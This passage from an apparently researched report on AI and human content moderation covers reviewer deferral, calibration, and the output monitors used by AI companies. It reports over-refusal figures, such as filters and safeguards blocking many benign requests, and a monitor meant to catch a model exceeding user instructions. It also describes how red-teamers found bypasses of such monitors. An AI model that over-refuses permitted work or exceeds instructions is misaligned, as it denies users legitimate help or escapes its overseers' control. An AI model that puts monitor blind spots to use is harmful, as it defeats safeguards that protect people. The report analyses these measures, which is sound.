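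In one test, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with simulated reviewers who were 90% reliable on all tweets. They compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged in African-American English and in other English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the reviewers. When the system deferred to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the gap rose to 0.449, about twice that of the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better on this measure. A service therefore has to measure such gaps for the whole pipeline, because it cannot infer them from separate results for the classifier and the reviewers.

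Reviewers' accuracy also changes over a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their router tracks the reviewer's recent accuracy. On the same collection of tweets, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy declined steadily, it raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. They did not test it with real moderators. The router gets data about reviewers only from the cases it sends them, so if it has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered.

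### Why the score has to be calibrated

The cost rule treats the score as a probability, so it works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of items scored 0.9 are harmful, for example. If only 70% of the items scored 0.95 are harmful, the service still blocks them all, at an expected cost of 3 each, when a review would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed using a separate threshold for each class instead.

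A classifier can rank items well even when its scores don't match the actual probability of harm. The usual fix is to have people label a sample, compare the scores with how often the items were harmful, and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve has to be accurate only near the thresholds, because an item with a probability of 0.93 gets the same decision as one with 0.99. This is fairly easy near 0.90 but takes a lot of labelling near 0.02, where only about 20 in 1,000 items are harmful and a sample of a few hundred can't reliably distinguish 2% from 3%.

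Asking a language model how confident it is in a moderation decision is the simplest way to get a score, but it works badly. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models judge which of two texts people would prefer. On one standard benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo was right 72% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which judgements were wrong. If one picks a correct and an incorrect judgement at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence in about 55% of cases for GPT-4 Turbo and 49% for the much smaller Mistral-7B, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

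These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the problem remained in November 2026, when Derner still had to construct a confidence score instead of asking the model for one. Telling a model how serious each mistake would be is not a reliable substitute either. Derner cites studies in which such instructions hardly changed how often models abstained, or changed it in the right direction but by too little.

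One alternative is to read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Jung and colleagues found them nearly as overconfident as stated confidence, although somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count the votes, but the votes are often unanimous. If unanimous "harmful" votes are right 88% of the time and the threshold for blocking is 90%, the service will never block anything automatically, however obvious the case. Derner found this problem in two of six model configurations, where a system that relied on ten votes alone never let the robot carry out a clear instruction. Derner's own system combined the votes with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity. On an outside benchmark, it cut the average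 penalty per decision for those two configurations from 0.49 to 0.13 and 0.09, but it needed eleven model calls for every decision.

Jung and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by showing it a few past judgements by one person and asking for its answer. They repeated this for up to five people and averaged the results. If the answers disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 Turbo, this method reduced the average error in confidence from over 21 points to 9.5.

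### Predicting when a moderation model is wrong

A service can also train a second, small model to predict the first one's mistakes. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested this on moderation with nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. They used one dataset of 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and another of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with categories such as drugs and military conflict.

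Each language model had to answer with a single digit, meaning no, yes, too little evidence, or a rule too unclear to apply. Bachar and colleagues collected three kinds of predictor: the probabilities behind the digit (such as how high the top one was and how far ahead of the second), the model's stated confidence, and the two "inconclusive" answers. A simple regression used these to estimate the probability that the answer was correct, and answers whose probability fell below a threshold went to a person. The researchers also tried having the model write out its reasoning first, but left this out of their results because it made the model more confident without making the confidence more accurate.

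The two "inconclusive" answers let the service send cases to different people. A video with a missing transcript can go to a senior reviewer, while a post that falls between two definitions can go to whoever writes the rules. Stated confidence was useful as one signal among several, since costs rose by roughly 5–15% when the researchers removed it.

On the English texts, the combined predictor beat the best single signal for all seven models tested. With GPT-4o mini, it escalated 148 of about 900 test cases instead of 331, and the reported cost fell from $132 to $38 (71%). For the other six models, the reported cost fell by 29% to 45%. Results on the videos were mixed. The reported cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o mini but did not fall for the two Qwen models or Llama. For two of the nine models, it was higher than the cost of never escalating.

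The reported savings are too large, though. The study's formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the cost of each caught one, so it counts every catch twice. The published scores for GPT-4o mini imply that about 105 of the 148 escalated cases were errors and that another 45 errors got through. The study put the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. Counting each catch once, the total is 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140 times the cost of an error. On the same scale, trusting every answer would have cost 150, and using the best single signal about 245. So the predictor is much better than a single signal at choosing what to escalate, but it saves only about 7% compared with having no reviewers, not the 70% implied by the reported costs of $38 with the predictor and $127 for trusting every answer.

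The high weight given to a review explains most of this. Because a review counts as 0.64 of an error, escalation lowers the total only if the machine would have got more than 64% of the escalated cases wrong. If a review counted as a tenth of an error, the same 148 escalations would bring the total down to about 60. The study also gives a false block and a missed harm the same weight, which is why it needs only one threshold. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice these weights vary with severity and the reviewer's expertise, and that their method needs labelled examples.

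### What "Trust or Escalate" guarantees

The calibration of a score may itself be unreliable because it comes from a limited sample. Jung and colleagues added a statistical guarantee to address this. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, such as 85%, and the method finds a confidence threshold above which the model meets that level.

The procedure starts with human judgements on a few hundred cases (500 in the main experiments). It first sets a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, so that the model decides only the cases where it is most confident, and counts how often the model disagrees with people. From that count it calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance variation in the sample. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds 15%. Cases go first to a cheap model, and those below its threshold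 go to a stronger one. The system abstains if even the strongest model is not confident enough.

On a set of real chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the system decided 63% of the cases and abstained on the rest. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% the researchers had set. The strongest model, GPT-4 Turbo, made only 17.5% of the judgements. When the researchers calibrated GPT-4 Turbo alone, without the allowance for sampling error, it met the target in only 54% of the splits. People also had more difficulty with the cases on which the system abstained. Agreement among human judges was 82% on those cases and 90% on the others.

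The guarantee assumes that the sample comes from the same stream of cases the system will later judge. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on the output of some chatbots and tested on the output of others, the target still held more than 90% of the time. That is a fairly mild change compared with a new scam or a breaking news event. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the majority of human judges, who can be wrong, averaged over all the cases the system decides. The system may do much worse on an individual case or a small group of cases in one dialect.

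The method's biggest weakness for moderation is that its target applies to the average over all decisions. Jung and colleagues tested preferences between two texts, where both answers are common. Harmful posts are rare, so a system that released everything would meet almost any target and also score well on accuracy. A platform would have to apply the method separately to blocks and to releases, and the target for releases would have to be far higher than the share of posts that are harmless.

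In the paper's title, "escalate" means moving a case to a stronger model. The last model abstained on 37% of the chatbot conversations, and the method does not cover what happens to those cases.

### A middle tier without people

In other systems, too, cases that "go to review" are sent to another machine. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter of this kind in November 2026. They put Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sent in 970 test prompts. Of these, 720 are labeled harmful in the benchmarks and 250 are labeled safe, though many of the safe ones sound dangerous.

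Prompts with a harm score below 0.3 went straight to the language model, and Jev blocked those at 0.9 or above. For scores in between, the language model wrote a reply and Jev judged it without seeing the prompt. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared this method with using no filter and with using a single threshold of 0.5.

| | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Replies checked |
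|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Thresholds at 0.3 and 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 79 |

The second check blocked 13 of the 79 replies. One of the researchers read those 13 and found six harmless. Checking the reply helps in some cases. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the single threshold blocked it, but the reply scored 0.03 and was sent. A question about how to choke an opponent in judo failed both checks.

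The middle tier is less useful than the table suggests. When the researchers raised the single threshold to 0.765, so that it also refused 10 safe prompts, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% for the two-threshold version. Tuning the two-threshold version too lowered its figure to 3.9%. The researchers also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing refusals of at most 10% of safe prompts, and tested them on the remaining 40%. Both designs refused 14% of the safe prompts in that test, and the best two-threshold version they found didn't use its middle tier. With only 250 safe prompts in total, some of this is chance.

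An "answered" prompt did not always get a harmful reply either. The researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's replies to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9 make more sense for a demonstration than for a real service. Under the cost rule, with a reliable reviewer, they imply that a missed harm is only 3.3 times as bad as a review, and a false block 10 times as bad. Few companies would consider wrongly refusing a question three times as bad as helping with a harmful request.

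People took no part in these decisions, except to check some of them afterwards. A company running such a filter could truthfully say that it escalates 8.1% of prompts for further review, even though its automatic share would be 100%. OpenAI's monitor for dangerous topics, which the next section describes, also passes cases from a fast model to a slower one. A published escalation rate therefore doesn't show what share of cases people review unless the company says who or what does the reviewing.

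### Where routing fails

A router can only send reviewers the cases that the classifier is unsure about. If the classifier gives a harmful post a score of 0.001, no reviewer will see it, and the cost rule would also release it unless a missed harm cost more than 1,000 reviews. In the experiment with Jev, 11 of the 40 harmful prompts that got an answer had scored below 0.3 and went through without a second check. The other 29 passed the second check.

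Adding reviewers to the band does not catch these confident errors and can even hide them, because reviewers label only uncertain cases. If the company retrains and recalibrates its classifier on those labels alone, it never learns how often the classifier's confident decisions are wrong. To find out, it needs people to check a random sample of items from outside the band.

Calibration also gets worse as content changes. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated in an ordinary month, and then a coordinated campaign makes the odds that any given post is harmful ten times higher. Posts that look the same as before still get the same scores, but a post with a score of 0.02 now has about a 17% chance of being harmful. Releasing it has an expected loss of 8.5 in the running example, and the rule still releases it. New slang or a new type of scam can cause similar errors even if the amount of harm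 stays the same. Recalibrating on old data does not always fix this. Derner cites research in which a correction fitted to one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

One pair of thresholds will not suit every kind of content. A missed threat may be more serious than a missed piece of spam, and some kinds of harmful content get lower scores than others. The two collections of harmful prompts in the Jev experiment had average scores of 0.98 and 0.87. With the threshold at 0.5, the model answered 0.4% of the prompts in the first collection and 7.5% of those in the second. A company that had tested only on the first would have greatly overestimated its filter. The meaning of a score can also vary by language, so 0.9 might mean a 90% chance of harm in English but 70% in a language with little training data.

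Separate thresholds for each category and language would solve this, but each one needs its own labelled sample. Under the method that Jung and colleagues use, a service must check about 230 randomly chosen decisions by a classifier, and find no mistakes, to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 20 categories in 50 languages, that makes 230,000 labelled items, which the service would have to replace whenever the content changed. It will probably not have enough reviewers to do this for the smaller languages, and will have to use a larger language's threshold or accept that it doesn't know how often the classifier is wrong.

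## How AI companies block model outputs in real time

A chatbot's reply can't wait for a human reviewer, so AI companies usually pass doubtful replies to a slower, more capable model. OpenAI has the best-documented system of this kind and published early figures for it in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code.

### OpenAI's two tiers

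OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as if it could. It used two other models to scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final reply.

The first is a fast classifier that checks only whether a text is about biology. If it is, a second model, the reasoning monitor, assigns the reply to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats; otherwise the text goes through. The main categories are weapons help with almost no legitimate use, practical help that could be used to make either a vaccine or a weapon (high-risk dual use), and general scientific explanation. The category determines whether the user sees the reply, without any human involvement.

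The first tier checks only whether a message is about biology, not whether it is harmful, so it should escalate a pupil's question about photosynthesis as well as a dangerous one. This is much easier than assessing harm, so a small model can do it for every message. If the model wrongly flags a recipe as biology, the only result is an unnecessary second check. But a biological text it misses never reaches the monitor, so OpenAI set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content.

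The monitor matters only when the agent's own training fails. OpenAI tested that training with prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who attack a system on the company's behalf to find its weaknesses. Without the monitor, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of these prompts and to 96.9% of a selection of difficult prompts resembling real traffic.

### What the 2025 figures measured

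OpenAI tested the two tiers separately, on different material.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to recognise | Biology, as opposed to other topics | Weapons help or risky dual-use help, as opposed to other biology |
| Test set | Prompts and replies representing ordinary traffic | Hard cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use replies |
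| Labels | Synthetic, presumably produced by a model | By hand, by biology experts who cross-checked their standards |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

If both recalls applied to the same harmful replies and the two models' misses were unrelated, the fraction of harmful replies caught would be 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. Whether the misses are related makes little difference, since the result would be 79.8% if they didn't overlap at all and 83.8% if they overlapped completely.

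The first condition matters far more, and it doesn't hold. The classifier's 96% recall was measured on all biology content, nearly all of it harmless, so its recall on dangerous biology could be higher or lower. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a test that included its predecessor's failures, so the monitor probably did better on more typical requests. The system also scans a conversation at several points and may catch at one what it missed at another. The 80% therefore shows how the two recalls combine, but it isn't an estimate of how much harm OpenAI blocked.

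The classifier's precision mostly affects how much computation the system needs. With these figures, it escalates about 1.3 texts to the reasoning monitor for every one that is about biology. If biology made up 5% of traffic, the monitor would have to check only 6.5% of all traffic.

The monitor's precision matters more to users, because its mistakes block legitimate replies. About a third of the replies it flagged in the test were acceptable. Real traffic differs from the test in two ways that pull in opposite directions. Harm is much rarer, which lowers precision, but most harmless questions are also much easier to recognise as harmless, which raises it. Suppose that one in 10,000 biology conversations is harmful and that the monitor catches 83.8% of those. Its precision then depends almost entirely on how often it blocks harmless ones:

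| Harmless biology conversations blocked | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% |

The test doesn't show which row is closest to the truth. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured recall over precision and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

### The 98.7% figure

In its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, OpenAI judged that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The company had put a reasoning monitor on the two models, and the monitor blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations in a simulation. The later figure of 83.8% came from a test set built to be hard, so it doesn't mean that the monitor got worse.

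The simulation left out users who try again after a block, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for them. This is a large omission, because if each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A user who repeats the same request will usually get the same result, while one who learns from each block may succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

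OpenAI argues in its system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from 2026, that a single missed reply is less worrying because an attacker would probably need tailored help with many steps, and frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. If a monitor caught only 80% of harmful replies, the chance of five in a row getting through would be about 3 in 10,000. But this calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated, and an attacker who finds a blind spot in the monitor can use it for all five.

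The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found such blind spots when it attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release. According to OpenAI's card for that model, the institute needed six hours of expert work to find a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. With GPT-5.6 it found such methods in every round of testing, often within hours, and it expects further testing to find more. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses each time. Still, recall measured on a fixed set of conversations is weak evidence of protection against someone who has found such a method.

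In its own automated search for attacks on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete, which is closer to the actual danger. With blocking off, the best attack found let the model solve 83.0% of the tasks in a benchmark. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0%, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack.

### Pausing a reply while a second model checks it

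The design has since spread from biology to cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 had the same two tiers for cybersecurity, and GPT-5.6 used one system for both fields. OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers with the GPT-5.6 family and kept them for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which reads text, an activation classifier checks the numbers inside the model as it writes for patterns that suggest harmful content is about to follow. If it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the reply ends. Otherwise, the text resumes. Because these patterns differ from one model to the next, OpenAI has to train a new set of classifiers for each model. OpenAI pauses replies this way only for higher-risk uses.

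With activation classifiers, only users whose replies look suspicious have to wait. Without this selective pause, a monitor either makes every user wait or lets some see text it later withdraws. Users of the ChatGPT agent, for example, could sometimes glimpse forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the system blocked the final answer, although OpenAI thought such summaries were unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

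Astra's first tier also includes topical classifiers that read activations and newer versions of the text classifiers. If any of them flags a conversation, the reasoning monitor examines it. This rule raises recall by an amount that depends on how much the classifiers' misses overlap. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of the relevant texts will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, and 10% if they miss the same texts. False flags also accumulate, but in the first tier they lead only to an extra check.

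The figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that overlapping misses are a real problem. OpenAI measured the recall of the whole two-tier system on difficult conversations from real traffic, its investigators and synthetic data.

| Recall | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Suppose the overall figure counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the reply. The system missed 5.2% of the conversations it should have caught in biology and 19.4% in cybersecurity. If the two scans' misses were independent, it would have missed about 1.3% and 5.1%. In cybersecurity, scanning the prompt as well as the reply raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. A second scan by similar models following the same rules seems to catch far fewer additional conversations than its own recall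 suggests. OpenAI trains the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

OpenAI gives no precision for GPT-5.6's monitoring system, so these figures can't show how many legitimate conversations it stopped.

### SecureBio's test of Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra for both kinds of error with its safeguards on. The BioTIER test contains requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and others that it considers benign.

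| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests meant for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra, the newer system, answered 17.1% of harmful requests, compared with 33.8% for the older one, but it refused almost five times as many benign requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse it is to answer one than to refuse a legitimate researcher. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, Astra would be better only if answering a harmful request were at least 221 times as bad as refusing a benign one. Most people would easily accept that ratio for help with a pandemic pathogen, but whether they would accept it for minor laboratory advice is less obvious.

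In this test, a refusal is either a block by the safeguards or a reply that a panel of models judged not to answer the question. The test therefore measures how the whole product responds to users, but not how much the monitor contributed. The 17.1% also doesn't directly measure danger, because SecureBio chose which requests deserved refusal and had noted in its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol that the replies it didn't count as refusals varied in risk.

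In OpenAI's own test of biology refusals, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely without any monitor. Extra safeguards are very unlikely to make a model refuse less, so the gap between 99.8% and 82.9% must come mainly from differences in the requests and in what counts as success. OpenAI accepts a harmless, general answer as safe, whereas SecureBio's test may count the same answer as a failure to refuse.

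### Blocks that the rules intend

Even a monitor that applies its rules perfectly blocks some legitimate requests. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same help. A defender may write a small program that exploits a flaw to show that the flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its default safeguards and 92% for organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

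OpenAI intends this difference, so it counts a default block on a defender's request as correct when it calculates precision, though the defender would call it a false block. The monitor checks the content against the rules for that account and can't detect whether an unknown user is honest. Precision measured against a company's rules therefore leaves out the harm the rules themselves cause, such as blocking a defender's legitimate work.

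Before the launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks could also mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Filters at other companies

Anthropic's counterpart is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The company reported in 2025 that the filters increased the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. A later version, described in early 2026, refused 0.05% of real traffic. It too runs a light check on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more computing power.

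These rates are measured over all traffic, so they show how often an ordinary user will run into the filter much better than test-set precision does. A fall from 38 extra refusals in 10,000 to 5 refusals in 10,000 is a clear gain for users, even though the two measures differ slightly. The rates don't show how many refusals were justified, but many probably weren't, because harmful requests are rare.

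Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, Anthropic used probes, small classifiers similar to the company's earlier ones, to watch for three categories of cyber activity. It also gave access only to vetted partners.

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can set separate blocking thresholds for categories such as harassment and dangerous content, but they can't switch off certain core protections, such as those for children. According to Google's documentation in 2025, the threshold applies to the probability that content is harmful, not to how severe the harm would be. A filter of this kind may block a mild insult that it scores as very likely to be harmful and release a threat that it scores as less likely to be. Under the cost rule in the previous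 section, a developer would want to consider both probability and severity. Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, instead rates text by severity, from safe to high. Because the customer's choice of threshold can change the block rate considerably, a single rate for "Gemini" or "Azure" would mean little.

Filters also differ in which text they check. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) mentions filters on the model's input, along with a fixed instruction that reminds the model of the safety policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems check both input and output.

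### Filtering the prompt, the reply or both

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, compared applying Microsoft's filter to the prompt, the reply or both. They used 1,250 prompts that annotators had written about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once, and people labelled the prompts and replies.

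Each arrangement was judged by two measures. Usefulness is the fraction of all turns in which the user sees a harmless and relevant reply. Harmful exposure is the fraction of all turns in which the user sees a harmful one. Both measures count every turn, including those where a reply is blocked, so a system can't improve its score by blocking more replies and counting only the rest.

| | Turns blocked | Harmful exposure | Usefulness |
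|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 46 (3.68%) | 94.0% |
| Prompt only | 622 | 16 (1.28%) | 47.8% |
| Reply only | 120 | 30 (2.40%) | 85.7% |
| Prompt and reply | 651 | 12 (0.96%) | 45.8% |

No arrangement is best on both exposure and usefulness. Hu and colleagues recommend setting a limit on exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement that stays within it. A company with a limit of 2.4% would filter only replies, while one with a limit of 2% would have to filter prompts. None of the three arrangements could meet a limit of 0.9%.

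The reply filter stopped only 16 of the 46 harmful replies, a recall of 35%. Filtering replies looks attractive because the models had already dealt safely with most of the harmful prompts, but this filter also blocked many safe replies. Of the 120 replies it blocked, 104 were harmless and relevant, a precision of 13%. At least 78 of those were safe answers to harmful prompts, and some may well have been refusals that mentioned the forbidden subject. The paper's false positive rate of 2.08% for this arrangement excludes these answers because it counts only blocked turns that began with a safe prompt. Hu and colleagues note that the filter suits short texts that resemble prompts, so one designed for replies might do better.

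Only 41 of the 622 turns that prompt filtering blocked began with a safe prompt. The other 581 were the kind it is meant to block, but they still contribute to its low usefulness score, because a standard notice counts as useless while a refusal that addresses the request and suggests something safer counts as useful. That is a reasonable way to value a chatbot's replies, especially when someone has asked about self-harm. A company that cared only about wrongly blocked questions would see a much smaller difference, 3.28% of turns against 2.08%.

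A second experiment produced the same ranking. It used 5,654 prompts from a public collection, a different filter and replies from GPT-5, and this time language models did the grading. Usefulness was 84.3% with a filter on prompts, 92.6% with a filter on replies and 83.2% with both. Harmful exposure was 0.28%, 0.62% and 0.19%, respectively.

The study also includes a replay of 150,454 real prompts from two days of traffic, where harm was far rarer. Filtering both prompts and replies blocked about 224 turns. Removing the prompt filter cut that by about 50, to about 172, and raised the number of harmful replies shown from about 118 to 120.

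The filters appeared much less precise in the replay of real traffic. With filters on both prompts and replies, 79% of blocks fell on safe prompts, compared with 10% in the first experiment. Some of those blocks may have been right, since a safe prompt can get a harmful reply. The labels also came from an automatic grader, because privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations, and with harm this rare the grader's mistakes could distort the counts. Even so, a larger share of blocks on safe prompts is expected when a filter moves from a test full of harmful prompts to ordinary use.

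### Rewriting a reply instead of blocking it

Hu and colleagues also tried replacing flagged replies. A small language model rewrote each one, or wrote a refusal suited to the request, and the filter checked the result again. In the first experiment, this reduced blocked turns from 120 to 3 and raised usefulness from 85.7% to 95.0%. People judged all 117 new replies safe and relevant. Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40% because the 30 harmful replies that the filter had missed were never sent for rewriting.

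The quickest version took about half a second on average to choose a type of rewrite and produce the text, not counting the filter checks. Using a large language model to choose the type raised the total to almost 14 seconds. The new replies had weaknesses that the usefulness score didn't reflect. Some replies about self-harm left out information about crisis services, which may be the most important part of such an answer.

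Rewriting replies would also distort the statistics, much as demoting comments does on TikTok. A company that reports only blocks would report 3 interventions instead of 120, even though the same number of harmful replies reached users.

### When the model acts

A check on the final reply comes too late if the model has already sent an email or deleted a file. For Astra, OpenAI therefore runs a separate monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions during a task for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. Unlike the filters described so far, this monitor is mainly meant to catch misconduct by the model. It can pause or end the task when it detects a serious problem.

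The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. What it can do also depends on how a customer connects to Astra. When requests reach OpenAI without an identifier that links them into one conversation, the monitor can examine them and alert the customer, but it can't automatically pause the task. A company could therefore truthfully say that it monitors a request that it can't automatically stop.

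In some products, the monitor pauses a task automatically and the user sees an explanation. The user, rather than a trained reviewer, then decides whether it is safe to continue.

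## How escalated cases reach a person

When a monitor pauses a task and the user decides whether to resume it, the company doesn't need a reviewer for that case. Other cases that software doesn't settle go to the company's staff, who can handle a limited number a day. How the company fills and orders their queue determines which cases they see and how soon.

### What enters the queue

Items with scores in the review band make up only part of the queue. User reports add posts the classifier may have scored as harmless, along with many that somebody simply disliked. Appeals add items the service has already blocked, and random checks add items nobody has questioned. A service may also queue a whole account after several flags, even if no single flag would have justified a review.

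Companies reserve some decisions for people, however confident the software is. A service can restore a post it wrongly deleted, but it can't take back an alert that a user may be suicidal. Adults who use ChatGPT can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Software detects the risk and notifies the user that an alert is possible, but OpenAI sends the alert only if a small team of trained reviewers agrees there may be a serious safety concern. Reviewers also help decide whether to alert a teenager's parents, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

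### Which case comes first

Taking cases in order of arrival would be simple, but a video can gain a million views while reviewers work through old spam. Meta has described ranking its queue by the severity of the suspected violation, the speed at which the content is spreading and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. A basic version multiplies the three:

expected harm per hour of waiting = probability × severity × views per hour

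A review queue can rank cases by multiplying the chance that a post breaks the rules, its severity and its views per hour. An insult with a 60% chance, a severity of 1 and 50 views an hour would score 30. A medical hoax with a 30% chance, a severity of 5 and 4,000 views an hour would score 6,000, so a person should review it first. But a threat against a named person, with a 20% chance, a severity of 50 and three views an hour, would also score only 30, which is too low because the danger to the target doesn't depend on how many people read the threat. Threats and suicide risk therefore need their own queue, with a deadline for each case.

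The best review order depends on whether items stay visible while they wait. Under the cost rule described earlier, it is more useful to review an item with a 50% chance of being harmful than one with an 85% chance. But if both stay up, the one with the 85% chance is more likely to be doing harm in the meantime. A service can hide both and review the more uncertain one first, but then anyone who uploaded a harmless post has to wait for it to reappear.

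Better risk scores can also reduce the number of images people must review. OpenAI has a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse, whose risk scores help reviewers choose what to examine first. In early internal tests, it cut the number of images needing review by 48% and found roughly as many abusive ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. The company also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This is the same result restated, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images makes each one 1.9 times as likely to be abusive.

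Some cases are too urgent to wait in a queue. When OpenAI runs Astra internally, it monitors the model for misbehaviour with a system that pages employees, who can stop the work.

### Sixty reviewers for the work of sixty-seven

If 12,000 cases a day enter a queue and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes 400 hours a day. If a reviewer has six productive hours in a shift, the service needs 67 reviewers on duty every day. With five-day weeks, it has to employ at least 94 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

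With only 60 reviewers on duty, the team handles 10,800 cases a day and the backlog grows by 1,200. After 30 days, 36,000 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than three days if reviewers take them in order of arrival. If they work by priority, urgent cases still move quickly, but the 1,200 lowest-ranked cases each day never reach a reviewer, so the software's ranking in effect determines their outcome.

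A team of 67 reviewers can handle 12,060 cases a day, only 60 more than arrive. If a news event brings in an extra 6,000 cases, the team needs 100 days to catch up. A team of 75 would catch up in four days.

A manager who is seven reviewers short can hire more, let the backlog grow, or ask reviewers to spend 108 seconds on each case instead of 120. Narrowing the review band is easier. Suppose the software blocks 48,000 items a day by itself, and reviewers, who make no mistakes in this example, block half of their 12,000 cases. The manager can remove 1,200 cases from the queue by letting the software block the 600 with the highest scores, of which 85% are harmful, and release the 600 with the lowest scores, of which 5% are harmful.

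| Per day | 67 reviewers, original band | 60 reviewers, narrower band |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| Automatic blocks | 48,000 | 48,600 |
| Blocks by people | 6,000 | 5,460 |
| Automatic share of blocks | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Extra false blocks | 0 | 90 |
| Extra missed harms | 0 | 30 |

The automatic share rises by a percentage point although the classifier is the same and the service makes 120 more mistakes a day. With the weights used earlier (1 for a review, 10 for a false block and 50 for a missed harm), those mistakes are equivalent to 2,400 reviews, twice the number the service saved.

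Keeping the band and letting the backlog grow would raise the automatic share just as much. A case that nobody has reached doesn't count as a human block, so human blocks would fall from 6,000 a day to 5,400, and the automatic share would also be 89.9% (48,000 out of 53,400). Readers could check for this if companies published the number of cases waiting and the typical wait alongside their automatic share.

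### Specialists and lawyers

A general reviewer usually chooses from a short list of outcomes, one of which is to pass the case on. The next person may know the language, the local politics or the slang of a particular drug trade. Lawyers help decide whether a post is illegal or whether the company may share a user's data.

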